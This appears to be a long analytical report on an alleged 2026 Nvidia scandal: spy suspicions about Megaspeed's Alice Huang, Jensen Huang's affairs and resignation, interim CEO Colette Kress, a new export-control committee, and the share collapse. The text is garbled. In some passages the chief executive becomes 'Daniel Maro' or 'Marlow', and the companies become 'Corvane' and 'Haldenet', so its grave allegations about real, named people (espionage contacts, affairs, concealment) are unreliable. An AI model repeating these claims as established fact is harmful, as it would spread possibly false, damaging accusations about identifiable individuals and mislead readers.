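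Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that officials drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and on the chip-smuggling investigation when they wrote a memo about her in 2026. The smuggling case could show that she had a motive to get close to Nvidia's chief executive, but that motive might have been profit rather than work for an intelligence service. The claim that she was a spy therefore rests mainly on the surveillance, which the government has not released. Intelligence assessments are also judgements, and analysts usually state how confident they are in them. Because the memo is still classified, outsiders cannot see how confident the analysts were.

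### What Trump and Lutnick heard

Unnamed sources told The New York Times that officials informed Trump in October 2025 that Huang had a relationship with a woman they presumed to be a spy. Trump took no action, according to the Times account relayed in ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). In January 2026 he cleared the way for sales of the H200 to China, as Huang had asked.

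If the sources are right, Trump made that decision knowing of the suspicion. He could still have believed the briefing and approved the sales, since the danger posed by the chips didn't depend on whom Huang was seeing. But the briefing gave him a reason to be more careful with Huang's advice on China. ABC News notes that Trump personally owned Nvidia shares and that the January deal gave the US government a 25% cut. Both gave him an interest in the sales going ahead, though neither is evidence that this interest led him to ignore the warning.

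The second warning came before Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026. Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw the drafting of a highly classified memo sent to senior officials. According to "multiple people briefed on the matter" who spoke to The New York Times, officials wrote in the memo that Huang "was in a close relationship with a Chinese spy".

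Huang was not on the original list of executives for the trip. Trump invited him late, and he joined the delegation when Air Force One stopped to refuel in Anchorage, Alaska. Accounts differ slightly on when Rubio spoke to Trump about him. Curi and Caputo write that Rubio warned Trump on the plane before it reached Anchorage, which would have left Trump a few hours to withdraw the invitation. In Public Trust Tracker's summary of the New York Times story, Rubio learned only during the stop that Huang was coming and then briefed the president, by which time Huang may already have been waiting to board. CNN reported the same account as the newspaper from a single source, which adds little confirmation if that source had also spoken to The New York Times.

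Asked on 9 November whether he had known at the time of the trip, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then." But he also said that day that intelligence officials might have shown him the warning and that he did not recall it: "Certainly, it didn't make much of an impact on me." This weakens his denial, because he cannot be sure he didn't see a warning he may have forgotten. It also suggests that he accepted that the warning existed, which his officials had not confirmed.

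If the unnamed officials are right, Rubio's warning was at least the second that Trump had received in seven months, according to The Jerusalem Post. Trump continued to treat Huang as a friend and adviser. Huang was a guest at the White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, and Trump presented Huang with the National Medal of Science on 8 October. Trump may never have heard the allegation, or he may have heard it twice and thought little of it; his behaviour is consistent with either.

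Multiple sources told Curi and Caputo that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was among those sent the memo. The Commerce Department did not comment, and there is no public evidence that he read it. On 14 May, while Trump was in China, Reuters reported that Lutnick's department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips. The timing looks bad, but at least some of the approvals were older than the memo. Nvidia had disclosed an H200 licence in February, and Huang said in March that the company had licences covering Chinese customers.

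A memo about Huang's private life was relevant to how far Commerce should rely on Nvidia, but it was no reason to refuse a particular Chinese buyer. The January rule relied partly on the exporter's own certificates, and officials who doubted the chief executive's judgement might have wanted to check those certificates more closely. Closer checks would probably have had little practical effect, because the Chinese government had halted some of the purchases that Washington allowed.

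### The report of 29 October 2026

The New York Times made the suspicion public on Thursday 29 October. It reported that US intelligence officials had determined that Alice Huang had developed a "close relationship" with Jensen Huang and was passing information to officials in Beijing. It also reported that the government was investigating her and that she might have been acting as a Chinese agent to get around the chip controls. According to the newspaper, Trump knew of the findings and had done nothing. The newspaper cited import records of Megaspeed's purchases to show how much business was involved.

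The newspaper's main sources were anonymous people whom officials had briefed on classified surveillance, along with other officials and people in the industry, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). People who were briefed can reliably report what the agencies concluded without having seen the evidence, so the report is much better evidence of what officials believed than of whether they were right. The White House, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, declined to comment.

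The newspaper's account also combined two kinds of inquiry with different standards. Intelligence analysts can conclude that someone is a spy while criminal investigators are still gathering evidence that a court would accept. So some outlets wrote that officials had "determined" that she was passing information and others wrote that she was under investigation for it, and they could both be accurate.

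An Nvidia spokesperson told ABC News that Jensen Huang talks to thousands of customers' executives every year and that his interactions with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected". The company was confident that the government would tell it about anyone it considered a threat to American industry. If the accounts of the memo are correct, senior officials had been warning one another about her for months without telling Nvidia. The government had good reason to keep quiet, because telling the company could have exposed the surveillance.

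Another spokesperson, John Rizzo, said that Megaspeed had received ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets. His statement addressed what Nvidia had given a customer, but it could not rule out a private conversation between two people, which Nvidia's records would not show.

Jensen Huang gave his first response to Bloomberg on the day of the report. *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), a repost of the Bloomberg story, quotes him saying that his interactions with Alice Huang had been "related to Megaspeed" and were "all completely normal and not unusual". He added that she no longer worked there and that the US government had not told him of its suspicions about her.

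These statements have not held up equally well. On 8 November Daniel Maro acknowledged an extramarital affair in a message to employees. He did not name the woman, but the message is hard to reconcile with his claim that the relationship had been all business. His claim that nobody had warned him is more plausible, since the reported warnings went to the president and senior officials. Corvane knew that Commerce was investigating Haldenet, because it had handled the request for records and its general counsel had written to the agents. Maro could have known about the investigation without knowing that intelligence officials believed Haldenet's former head was a spy.

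His claim about the chips was weaker. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," he told Bloomberg, adding that he thought the US government had done the same. A count of deployed chips would miss any that Megaspeed had never installed or had already moved, so it could not explain the shortfall that Bloomberg had found. The government's own statement describes one inspection in June 2025 and gives no result.

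Megaspeed told The New York Times that its current leadership had opened an internal investigation. Alice Huang did not respond. The newspaper called her position at Megaspeed unclear and cited a source who described her as less active there, which differs somewhat from Jensen Huang's account that she had left. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's claims or her employment status, or find out where she was, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

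### Targeting, deception and leaked secrets

The intelligence assessment, as reported, was mainly about Alice Huang, though much of the coverage treated the spy allegation as an accusation against Jensen Huang. A foreign intelligence service can target someone without that person's knowledge or help, so evidence that the ministry had recruited her and sent her to him would not show whether he had done anything wrong. The unnamed officials made this claim about her more directly than any other, and the surveillance could in principle prove it.

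Whether the woman deceived Huang depends on what he knew about her. Trump said he had asked Huang whether he knew that she was a suspected spy, and that Huang had said no. Trump believed him but had no separate knowledge of the matter. The phrase quoted from the memo, that Huang was "in a close relationship with a Chinese spy", does not show whether he knew.

An executive deceived by a companion may still have told her something important. If he trusted her, he might have mentioned a delivery schedule, a problem with a new chip or a conversation with the president, and seen no harm in it. An executive who suspected the truth might have disclosed nothing. The law also distinguishes careless remarks from deliberate leaks. Prosecutors in a trade-secrets case have to prove that the accused acted knowingly. The export regulations are stricter because telling a foreign national controlled technical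 information counts as an export, even in conversation, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

The New York Times reported that Alice Huang had passed information to Beijing, but *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner, 2026) points out that it remained unclear what the information was or whether any of it came from Jensen Huang. Even without him, she knew prices, delivery dates and what Nvidia's compliance staff asked about, because she headed a large Nvidia customer. Chinese officials trying to obtain restricted chips would have valued all of this. To show that Jensen Huang was the source of a leak, investigators would need to find something in her reports that she could have learned only from him.

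## From the board's inquiry to the resignation, 8 to 12 November

On Sunday 8 November, ten days after The New York Times' report, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and declared its confidence in Jensen Huang. By the end of Wednesday it had accepted his resignation. The board published no findings in between, and Nvidia gave no reason when it announced his departure. Explanations for his resignation therefore rest on timing, anonymous accounts and a few later remarks by people involved.

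### The inquiry and the apology

Nvidia's directors said in a statement on the Sunday that they were acting because of reports that foreign spies had targeted Huang. Independent directors, who are not company employees and are meant to judge management impartially, would form a committee to oversee the inquiry with outside lawyers. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, but promised to examine all available information. It also expressed "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team".

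The directors announced an inquiry into espionage. They did not mention the company's conduct rules or Huang's relations with employees, which within days mattered more to his position than the spy allegation.

Huang wrote to staff the same day. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he said in the email, which the company published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*. He apologised to his family, colleagues, directors and shareholders, promised to cooperate with the investigation and described himself as "fully committed to NVIDIA". He named nobody, gave no dates and did not say whether the affair involved anyone connected with the company. Most news organisations took the message as an admission about Alice Huang. That is the natural reading, since he was responding to reports about her, but his words would fit one affair or several.

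He addressed the security allegations separately and briefly, writing that he supported the board's investigation and was committed to protecting Nvidia and national security. He did not say whether he had told her anything confidential. A lawyer would probably have advised him to say no more on the day an inquiry opened.

### Lawyers and lawmakers

On Tuesday 10 November, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to run the investigation. Nvidia announced the appointment in one sentence. It gave no deadline or details of the investigation's scope, and did not commit to publishing the results.

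The Republican leaders of three House committees had also asked Huang to attend a closed-door briefing on 18 November. On Tuesday 10 November, one of them, Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast, threatened to subpoena Huang if he did not reply by the next day, according to ABC News' *Nvidia board reportedly preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang after alleged affairs* (2026).

President Trump was more sympathetic and called Huang "an honourable guy". ABC News reported that Trump said on Monday he had talked to Huang that day about the allegations, but Reuters reported him saying he had not discussed them with Huang. Reuters may have been relying on an earlier remark.

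### The reports of 11 November

On Wednesday The New York Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Its sources were five people who had worked at the company and spoke anonymously, according to *Jensen Huang said to have had relationship with Nvidia executive* (2026), The Business Times' republication of the story. Two of them described a video from a company conference in March, but the newspaper had not seen the video. When a reporter called Huang, he said, "I don't think you should be talking to me directly," and hung up. Nvidia did not immediately comment, and neither Reuters nor ABC News could verify the report.

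Minutes later, shortly before 6 pm, the Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to dismiss Huang over two affairs and might meet that day. Directors can't read a newspaper story, decide to remove a chief executive and have word of it reach a rival paper in a few minutes, so they must have known about the relationship with the subordinate, or at least the allegation, before the earlier story was published. They may have learned of it when reporters asked the company for comment, as reporters usually do before a story like this, but nobody has publicly established when the board found out.

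Two sources confirmed the plan to CBS News (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce*). The Financial Times reported that the directors met late that evening. Stanciuc still knew of no decision just after midnight in California (*Jensen Huang's fate hangs on Nvidia's board after overnight meeting*, 2026).

### What the company's rules required

The public edition of Nvidia's *Our Code*, dated 2023, opens with a letter from Huang and applies to every employee and board member. It does not explicitly ban relationships between managers and subordinates, but it lists "personal relationships", along with investments and outside jobs, among the things that may create a conflict of interest. Employees who may have a conflict must contact the company's employment lawyers for guidance, and if one arises, they must immediately stop taking part in decisions on the matter.

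For most managers this is workable, because the company can move one of the two people to another team or have someone else set the subordinate's pay and judge her work. It is harder for a chief executive, because every team is ultimately under him. Huang had about 60 direct reports, who presumably competed with one another for staff and money that he controlled. To step back from decisions about one of them, he would have had to tell someone with the authority to take over those decisions, which in practice meant the board.

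He could therefore have broken the code by not disclosing the relationship, even if the relationship itself was allowed. Human Resources Director's *Nvidia board prepares to oust Jensen Huang after second affair* (2026) explains that companies treat such relationships as a workplace matter because they raise questions about favouritism and about whether the reporting line still works. The code also refers employees to Nvidia's conflict-of-interest policy, which may be stricter.

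Alice Huang ran Megaspeed, which was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, so under the same rule a relationship with her was a possible conflict of interest whether or not she was a spy. Employees must also keep confidential information from anyone without a business need for it and give investigators "complete, accurate, and truthful information". The maximum penalty is dismissal.

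Exceptions require written approval from the board's compliance committee, and an exception for an executive officer may have to be made public. US securities rules require a listed company to have a code of ethics for its chief executive that covers conflicts between personal and professional relationships, or to explain why it has none. If the company waives that part of the code for him, it must disclose the waiver within four business days. Failing to act within a reasonable time on a known, material breach counts as an implicit waiver. So once Nvidia's directors had good evidence of a breach, they could not ignore it without disclosure.

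Other companies have written stricter rules. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, resigned in 2018 after lawyers confirmed a past consensual relationship with an employee, because Intel barred all its managers from such relationships. McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook in 2019 over one relationship with an employee, then sued him the next year, alleging that he had concealed others. He returned more than $105 million in a settlement. His case shows why a board cares whether an executive's first admission is complete, because the McDonald's directors had agreed the terms of his exit based on what he told them.

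### The resignation and its date

Nvidia filed notice of Huang's resignation with the US Securities and Exchange Commission at 8:52 am Eastern time on Thursday 12 November, 38 minutes before the stock market opened. According to the automated summary in secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026), the board had accepted the resignation with effect from 11 November. In a press release that day, Nvidia announced that he had resigned "effective immediately" as president, chief executive and director, and thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions". Some accounts date the resignation to 13 November, when outlets such as EconoTimes published their stories, but EconoTimes itself gives 11 November, citing the filing, and 12 November, citing the company.

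The press release gives no reason for the departure. Little can be inferred from this, because the form Nvidia used, an 8-K, requires a company to report that its chief executive has left and when, but not why. The requirements for directors are somewhat stricter. A company must describe the circumstances if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, or if shareholders remove him for cause. A director who leaves because his colleagues want him out does not necessarily fall into either category.

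By resigning from all his positions at once, Huang also gave up his seat on the board. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where directors can dismiss a chief executive but generally can't remove a fellow director without a shareholder vote. If the board had dismissed Huang as chief executive, he could have stayed on as a director and taken part in choosing his successor. His resignation spared the company that situation and allowed him to avoid a formal dismissal.

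It is fairly clear that the directors forced Huang out. The Wall Street Journal and CBS News both reported, citing sources, that the directors planned to remove him, and he resigned within hours of their reports. But the directors may not have voted to dismiss him before he offered to resign, and Nvidia had announced no finding that he broke a specific policy, as Mollman notes in *Nvidia Scandal Shows Why No CEO Is Above Company Rules*.

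### Why he had to go

The spy allegation started the scrutiny, but it doesn't explain the timing well. The directors had known of it since 29 October at the latest, and on 8 November they still backed Huang. Kim had been in place for about a day when they met, which was far too little time to interview witnesses or search years of messages. No significant new claim about espionage appeared in those three days either. The government could have told the directors something in private that changed their minds, but no report has said so.

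The relationship with the subordinate fits the timing much better, since it was the main news to emerge between the declaration of confidence and the resignation. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said on the morning of 12 November that the relationship made it "much tougher for the board to leave him in position", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). Reuters also reported a relationship with another employee, whom it did not identify.

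The best evidence for this explanation came later, from the people involved. Harvey Jones, whom the board had appointed chair, opened the 17 November earnings call by telling investors that the resignation had followed the disclosure of "personal behavior" that was "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", according to Kahl's *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (2026). A week later Huang told employees that he had violated some of the code, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang said he violated code of conduct, source says* (2026), which repeats a Reuters report based on one person familiar with the meeting.

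Neither remark makes clear which conduct was decisive. "Personal behavior" could cover Alice Huang as well as the executive. Jones also did not say whether Huang, an employee or a newspaper had made the disclosure. However, he did not cite a security breach, and a chair who gave investors a false reason on a call that regulators can check would have taken a serious risk.

According to The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026), the technology magazine Wired gave a different account, citing several sources: the directors' main motive was Huang's repeated dishonesty with them, not the affair. This would explain why they lost confidence in him so quickly. If Huang had told them about one relationship before they backed him in public, and they then learned of another, he had let them vouch for him on false information. They would also have had reason to doubt what he had told them about Alice Huang,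 which was the subject of their inquiry.

But the evidence for it is thin. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has published what Huang told the directors or when. The Korea Daily's summary appeared on 21 November, after investors and technology executives had begun campaigning for his return, so anyone who opposed the campaign had a motive to describe his offence as worse than an affair. *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian, 2026) puts the phrase in quotation marks, but Nvidia's press release does not contain it. The two explanations also overlap a good deal. Under Nvidia's code, the main offence in a relationship with a subordinate is failing to report it, so directors who objected to the relationship and directors who objected to the concealment could have been objecting to the same thing.

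Pressure from investors is the weakest explanation, at least in its simple form. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value between the opening of the investigation and Wednesday evening, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang after extramarital affairs* (2026). More than half of that loss followed the reports on Wednesday, when the shares fell about 8%, or some $320 billion for a company worth roughly $4 trillion. The reports of the relationship and of the planned dismissal came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the share price which one investors minded more. Analysts' comments suggest that many of them feared losing Huang. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities estimated that Nvidia's valuation could fall by 25% to 30%, or at least $1 trillion, if he left. Bernstein cut its target price from $400 to $200 on Thursday morning, before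 Nvidia had confirmed anything.

The directors may have worried more about lawsuits than about the share price. If the share price had been their only concern, they would probably have kept Huang. Ignoring a known breach of the code would have made them easier to sue, and CBS News reported a shareholder suit against Nvidia and Huang over the affair.

The board faced conflicting political pressure. Trump supported Huang, while Mast's deadline for a reply expired on the day the board met. Huang and Nvidia's representatives later agreed to appear before the three committees, so resigning did not get him out of the interview. But it meant the company would not have a sitting chief executive answering questions about a suspected spy, which the directors may have welcomed. No published account of their deliberations gives pressure from Congress as the reason.

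The evidence suggests that Marlow's relationship with a subordinate was the immediate cause of his resignation. The directors probably also objected to his failure to tell them about it, though this is unproven. A board might keep the chief executive of such a valuable company after an office affair, but this board was already defending Marlow against reports that a foreign intelligence service had got close to him through an affair. That probably made the directors less willing to forgive him.

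### Whether the board vouched for him too soon

Critics attacked the directors for backing Huang before anyone had investigated him. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) makes a stronger charge in its title than the record supports. The board wrote that it had no reason to believe secrets had leaked and, in the same sentence, that it would examine all the information. The directors were describing what they knew that day, and they were entitled to tell shareholders before trading resumed on Monday.

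It was also a weak assurance, because having no reason to believe something means little before you have looked into it. The directors hired their investigator two days later, but many readers would have taken the sentence to mean that somebody had already checked.

The declaration of confidence is much harder to defend. A large part of the inquiry's purpose was to help decide whether Huang deserved the board's confidence, and the investigators would report to the same directors who had already declared it. Employees who knew something damaging could reasonably have wondered whether the board wanted to hear it. On 29 October Huang had called his dealings with Alice Huang "all completely normal", and Nvidia's spokespeople had defended them as routine business. His apology on Sunday 8 November made that account look incomplete at best, which gave the directors another reason for caution. The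 board would have lost very little by opening the inquiry and stating that it had reached no view.

In the directors' defence, they turned on him three days after publicly supporting him, at what analysts thought could be enormous cost. A board wholly under his control would have waited for Kim's report, which could have taken months. But the directors appear to have acted on information from outside the inquiry that newspapers were already publishing or about to publish. *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance*, which Henriques (2026) wrote with the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and others, calls the episode a "real collapse of board oversight". That judgement depends partly on whether any director had heard about the relationship with the subordinate before November, which is still unknown. At least five people who had worked at the company knew enough about the relationship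 to describe it to a reporter.

The doubts about independence also extend to the people running the inquiry. Jones had been a director since 1993, throughout Huang's 33-year tenure, and YAC News points out that he sits on the board committees that handle investigations. The usual tests of independence look mainly at employment, payments and family ties, so long service does not disqualify a director. But an investigation into how Huang behaved and what he told his board would also have to examine what the directors, including Jones, knew and whether they should have questioned him sooner.

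## Nvidia under interim leadership, 12 to 23 November

Colette Kress ran Nvidia from Thursday 12 November until the board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. The shares fell as much as 14% at the open on her first day. She presented record quarterly results on 17 November, but by the close on Friday 20 November, Nvidia had lost more market value in a week than any company on record.

### Kress, Jones and the search for a successor

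Kress had been finance chief since September 2013, after nearly 25 years in finance jobs at companies including Cisco and Microsoft. The board made her interim chief executive until it found a permanent one, and left her in charge of finance. Nvidia announced no limits on her authority, so she could presumably decide on staff, customers and products as Huang had. The announcement did not give her his seat on the board.

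She was a sensible choice for an emergency. Investors knew her from earlier earnings calls, the next call was five days away, and probably few people knew the company's contracts and cash as well. She was less suited to deciding which chips Nvidia should build years ahead, and would have had to rely on the engineers. Over a few months this would hardly have mattered, because chip designs take years and the next ones were already under way.

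Kress's holding both jobs removed a check on the accounts. US law requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief each to certify the quarterly report, so a chief executive who doubts a figure can refuse to sign. While Kress held both posts, she alone would certify it. This became more awkward on 20 November, when Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays analysts' concern that Kress had overseen the finances now in question. She would have been running the company while investigators examined her own department's work, although an inquiry into a company's accounts is not an accusation against its finance chief.

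Harvey Jones, a former chief executive and executive chairman of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. Until then, Stephen Neal had led the outside directors as lead independent director, according to YAC News. A lead independent director usually runs the board meetings held without management and passes the board's views on to the chief executive. Huang, who was both founder and chief executive, had had no chair above him. After he left, Kress ran the company but was not a director, so Jones spoke for the board on the earnings call.

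Jones also had a great deal of money at stake. YAC News, an activist outlet, puts his holding in June at about seven million shares. If he kept them all, their value fell from about $1.67 billion at October's high to $880 million at the close on 20 November. Directors can own shares and still count as independent, and shareholders generally like them to own some. But Jones was leading the board, and a loss that large would have given him a strong personal reason to favour whatever would lift the share price fastest.

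The board said it would consider internal and external candidates for chief executive. By the earnings call on 17 November, the search had begun and the directors had said they did not intend to take Huang back, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Colette Kress Interim CEO After Huang Resigns* (2026) mentions Ian Buck, the engineer who led the creation of CUDA, as a possible successor, but Nvidia did not confirm that he was a candidate.

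Huang's way of managing had left the board without an obvious successor. He had about 60 direct reports, while a chief executive typically has around ten. At most large companies, a few of those ten run whole divisions with their own budgets and profits, and the board can judge from their record whether one of them could run the company. Huang's subordinates had narrower jobs. Huang himself weighed a chip's design against the cost of its software and the demands of a foreign government, so nobody below him had done a smaller version of his job.

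A successor would also have had to decide what to do with the 60 executives. Few people could manage that many without Huang's 33 years of experience at the company, but putting a new layer of managers between them and the chief executive would have amounted to demoting most of them, at a time when competitors would gladly have hired them. This made it hard for Nvidia to find a permanent chief executive. Having an interim one was fairly safe, however, because dozens of executives had heard Huang explain his plans directly and could carry on with them for some time.

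As late as January, Bloomberg had written that Huang was unlikely to be fired soon. The directors may have assumed the same, though boards often keep succession plans private.

### A committee for national security and exports

On 17 November, the day of the results, the board set up a standing committee, the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Its three members oversee Nvidia's national security policies, export control compliance and other trade risks. They must meet at least once a quarter, both with management and on their own, and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance.

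The chair is Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice chair of Goldman Sachs. The other members are Neal, a lawyer, and John Dabiri, a professor of aeronautics and mechanical engineering at the California Institute of Technology. None of them made a career in export control or intelligence, so their work will depend heavily on the experts they choose.

The most useful change is that Nvidia's existing national security and global trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on day-to-day operations. A compliance officer who distrusts a customer can therefore take the matter to the directors even if executives want the sale. This would have helped with Megaspeed only if someone on the compliance staff had been suspicious, but the staff had cleared the company.

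The arrangement had two weaknesses from the start. Kress directed the teams' daily work, but as finance chief she was also responsible for meeting the revenue forecast, and refusing a sale would make that harder. The committee was also required to meet only once a quarter, which is slow for this business. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received about $1 billion worth of equipment in its first three months, and a committee that met only quarterly could have missed all of it.

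Neal's membership raises the clearest doubt about the committee's independence. He used to chair Cooley, the law firm that handled Nvidia's incorporation in 1993, and still works there as senior counsel. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was a partner there for 20 years, according to YAC News. Because the committee oversees export compliance, it might well need to ask whether Teter should have emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed, and Neal would then be judging a longtime former colleague. Nothing published suggests that he would favor Teter, and the other two members could outvote him, but Nvidia could easily have appointed someone else.

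Nvidia's announcement does not mention Megaspeed or any past sale. Nvidia described the committee's job as improving how the company works from now on, and later planned to appoint a compliance chief with much the same task. It left past conduct to the board's separate inquiry under Joon Kim. Jones said that Nvidia was "committed to working constructively with government", and the board described the committee partly as a way to deal better with officials. This aim was understandable, since BIS restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies that week, but regulators will probably care more about which sales the committee stops.

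### Results from Huang's last full quarter

The quarter that Kress reported on 17 November had ended on 25 October, four days before The New York Times wrote about Huang and Alice Huang. Huang had led Nvidia for the whole quarter, so the results don't show how the company would do without him.

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier and $96.2 billion in the previous quarter. Net income also about doubled from a year earlier, to $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. "Our momentum is real," Kress said in Nvidia's press release. She told investors on the earnings call, "We've got this," according to *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Hinchliffe, 2026).

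Nvidia divides its data-centre customers into two groups. The largest cloud and internet companies, which it calls hyperscale, spent $60.1 billion in the quarter. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. These figures imply that hyperscale sales grew by about 70% and that the smaller customers' share of data-centre revenue rose from roughly 31% to 44%.

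That is good for Nvidia commercially, because the biggest cloud companies design their own AI chips and may one day need fewer of Nvidia's. It also makes the new committee's work harder, because Nvidia already knows who owns a customer like Microsoft but has to find out who owns small cloud companies that start ordering thousands of chips, as Megaspeed did.

Kress said the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the Blackwell racks, had shipped and was "off to an explosive start", and that plans for later products were on schedule. The first buyers include Google, Microsoft and Oracle, along with the AI cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius. Nvidia had also agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website is the main place developers publish open-weight models.

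For the quarter to January, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion, give or take 3%. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this was more than Wall Street expected. But the forecast covers 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after rising 20% in the quarter just ended. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. On $130 billion of sales, three percentage points are worth about $4 billion. Nvidia still made enormous profits, but an investor looking for signs of a slowdown could find some in these numbers, regardless of Huang's resignation.

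The forecast again included no revenue from selling data-centre chips to China, although Nvidia had begun shipping some H200s there. The company described the shipments as limited and as "legal and authorized" by US regulators, after a licensing process of more than six months, according to Ma. Excluding this revenue was cautious, because licences and Beijing's attitude were both unpredictable, and any sales would come on top of the forecast.

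Nvidia could forecast no sales to China and still depend on Chinese companies that rent its chips elsewhere. In 2025 it began to classify revenue by where the customer has its headquarters, so a Singaporean company that buys chips to rent to Alibaba would presumably appear under Singapore. BIS had imposed a licence requirement on that rental business the day before the results.

### From $239.24 to $125.53

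Nvidia's shares closed at $125.53 on 20 November, 47.5% below their October high of $239.24. That high was probably the highest closing price, since the shares had briefly traded at $243.37 on 6 October, according to *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), a German market report.

Nvidia's market value fell from $5.79 trillion to $3.04 trillion, a loss of $2.75 trillion. Ma puts the loss at $2.7 trillion. The first estimate assumes about 24.2 billion shares, including those Nvidia may have to issue to employees, based on its earnings of $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share, in the quarter. Nvidia had been the world's most valuable company, but by 20 November it was fourth, behind Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet.

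Working backwards from reported percentage changes gives approximate closing prices for the days in between:

| Period | Share price | Fall | Value lost | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October high to 6 November | $239 to $187 | 22% | $1.27 trillion | Report on Alice Huang, 29 October |
| 6 to 11 November | $187 to $174 | 7% | $0.32 trillion | Board inquiry and Huang's apology |
| 11 to 13 November | $174 to $163 | 6% | $0.26 trillion | Planned dismissal, resignation |
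| 13 to 19 November | $163 to $146 | 10% | $0.41 trillion | Export rule, results, first report of SEC inquiry |
| 20 November | $146 to $125.53 | 14% | $0.50 trillion | SEC accounting inquiry |

Almost half of the loss came before the board opened its inquiry, and much of that came before anyone outside the government had heard of the spy allegation. The week to 20 November was the seventh in a row in which the shares fell, and three of those weeks had ended before the report of 29 October. Figures in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) suggest that the price had already fallen to about $200 by the end of October, a loss of between $800 billion and $1 trillion. The report can have affected at most the last two days of that fall. EconoTimes cites a more general worry about whether AI companies can keep spending so much on data centres.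 Rising interest rates will also have hurt the share price, because they reduce what investors will pay for profits far in the future.

The leadership crisis most clearly affected Nvidia's shares in the week of 9 to 13 November, when they fell 12.75% while the main US share indexes rose (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise*, 2026). On the day of the resignation, its competitors AMD and Broadcom rose 5.9% and 5.5% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade*, 2026). Investors who had lost faith in AI would have sold those shares too. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Xinhua that if Nvidia's chips were no longer the best, customers would switch to AMD's or Google's, and that demand for chips was "not going down".

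Nvidia lost $573 billion in value that week by Dow Jones Market Data's count, then a record for any company, and about $901 billion the following week. *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026) gives both figures. After the resignation, the shares were down as much as 14% at the open on 12 November but only 4.3% at the close, so Nvidia regained about $400 billion of value within the day. By then investors knew that Kress was in charge and had had a few hours to consider that the chips were still selling.

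The second week's share price movements are much harder to attribute to Huang's absence, because between Monday and Thursday investors learned of the new export rule, the lower margin forecast, the board's refusal to take Huang back and a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC was investigating Nvidia. The share price cannot show how much each of these mattered. *Nvidia's Worst Losing Streak Since 2008 Now Has an SEC Problem* (South, 2026) lists a subpoena from California as another pressure.

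On Friday 20 November, Nvidia's shares were down 3.7% by late morning in New York, according to EconoTimes. That afternoon Reuters reported that SEC staff were examining possible accounting problems, and the shares ended the day down 14%. Roughly $360 billion of the day's loss came after the late-morning figure, most of it probably because of Reuters' report. The two people who briefed Reuters did not say what the problems were, and a source told The New York Times that the inquiry was at an early stage and might lead to no charges, according to Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*.

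Phillips cites a precedent that may have frightened some investors. The SEC also examined Nvidia's accounting in 2002, and the shares fell 81% in the year after the company disclosed the inquiry. The SEC closed the case after 19 months without a fine. Most technology shares were collapsing in 2002, so the 81% fall is poor evidence of how an accounting inquiry affects a share price. Phillips also lists five large companies whose shares were all lower a year after such an inquiry became public, but five cases are too few to show much.

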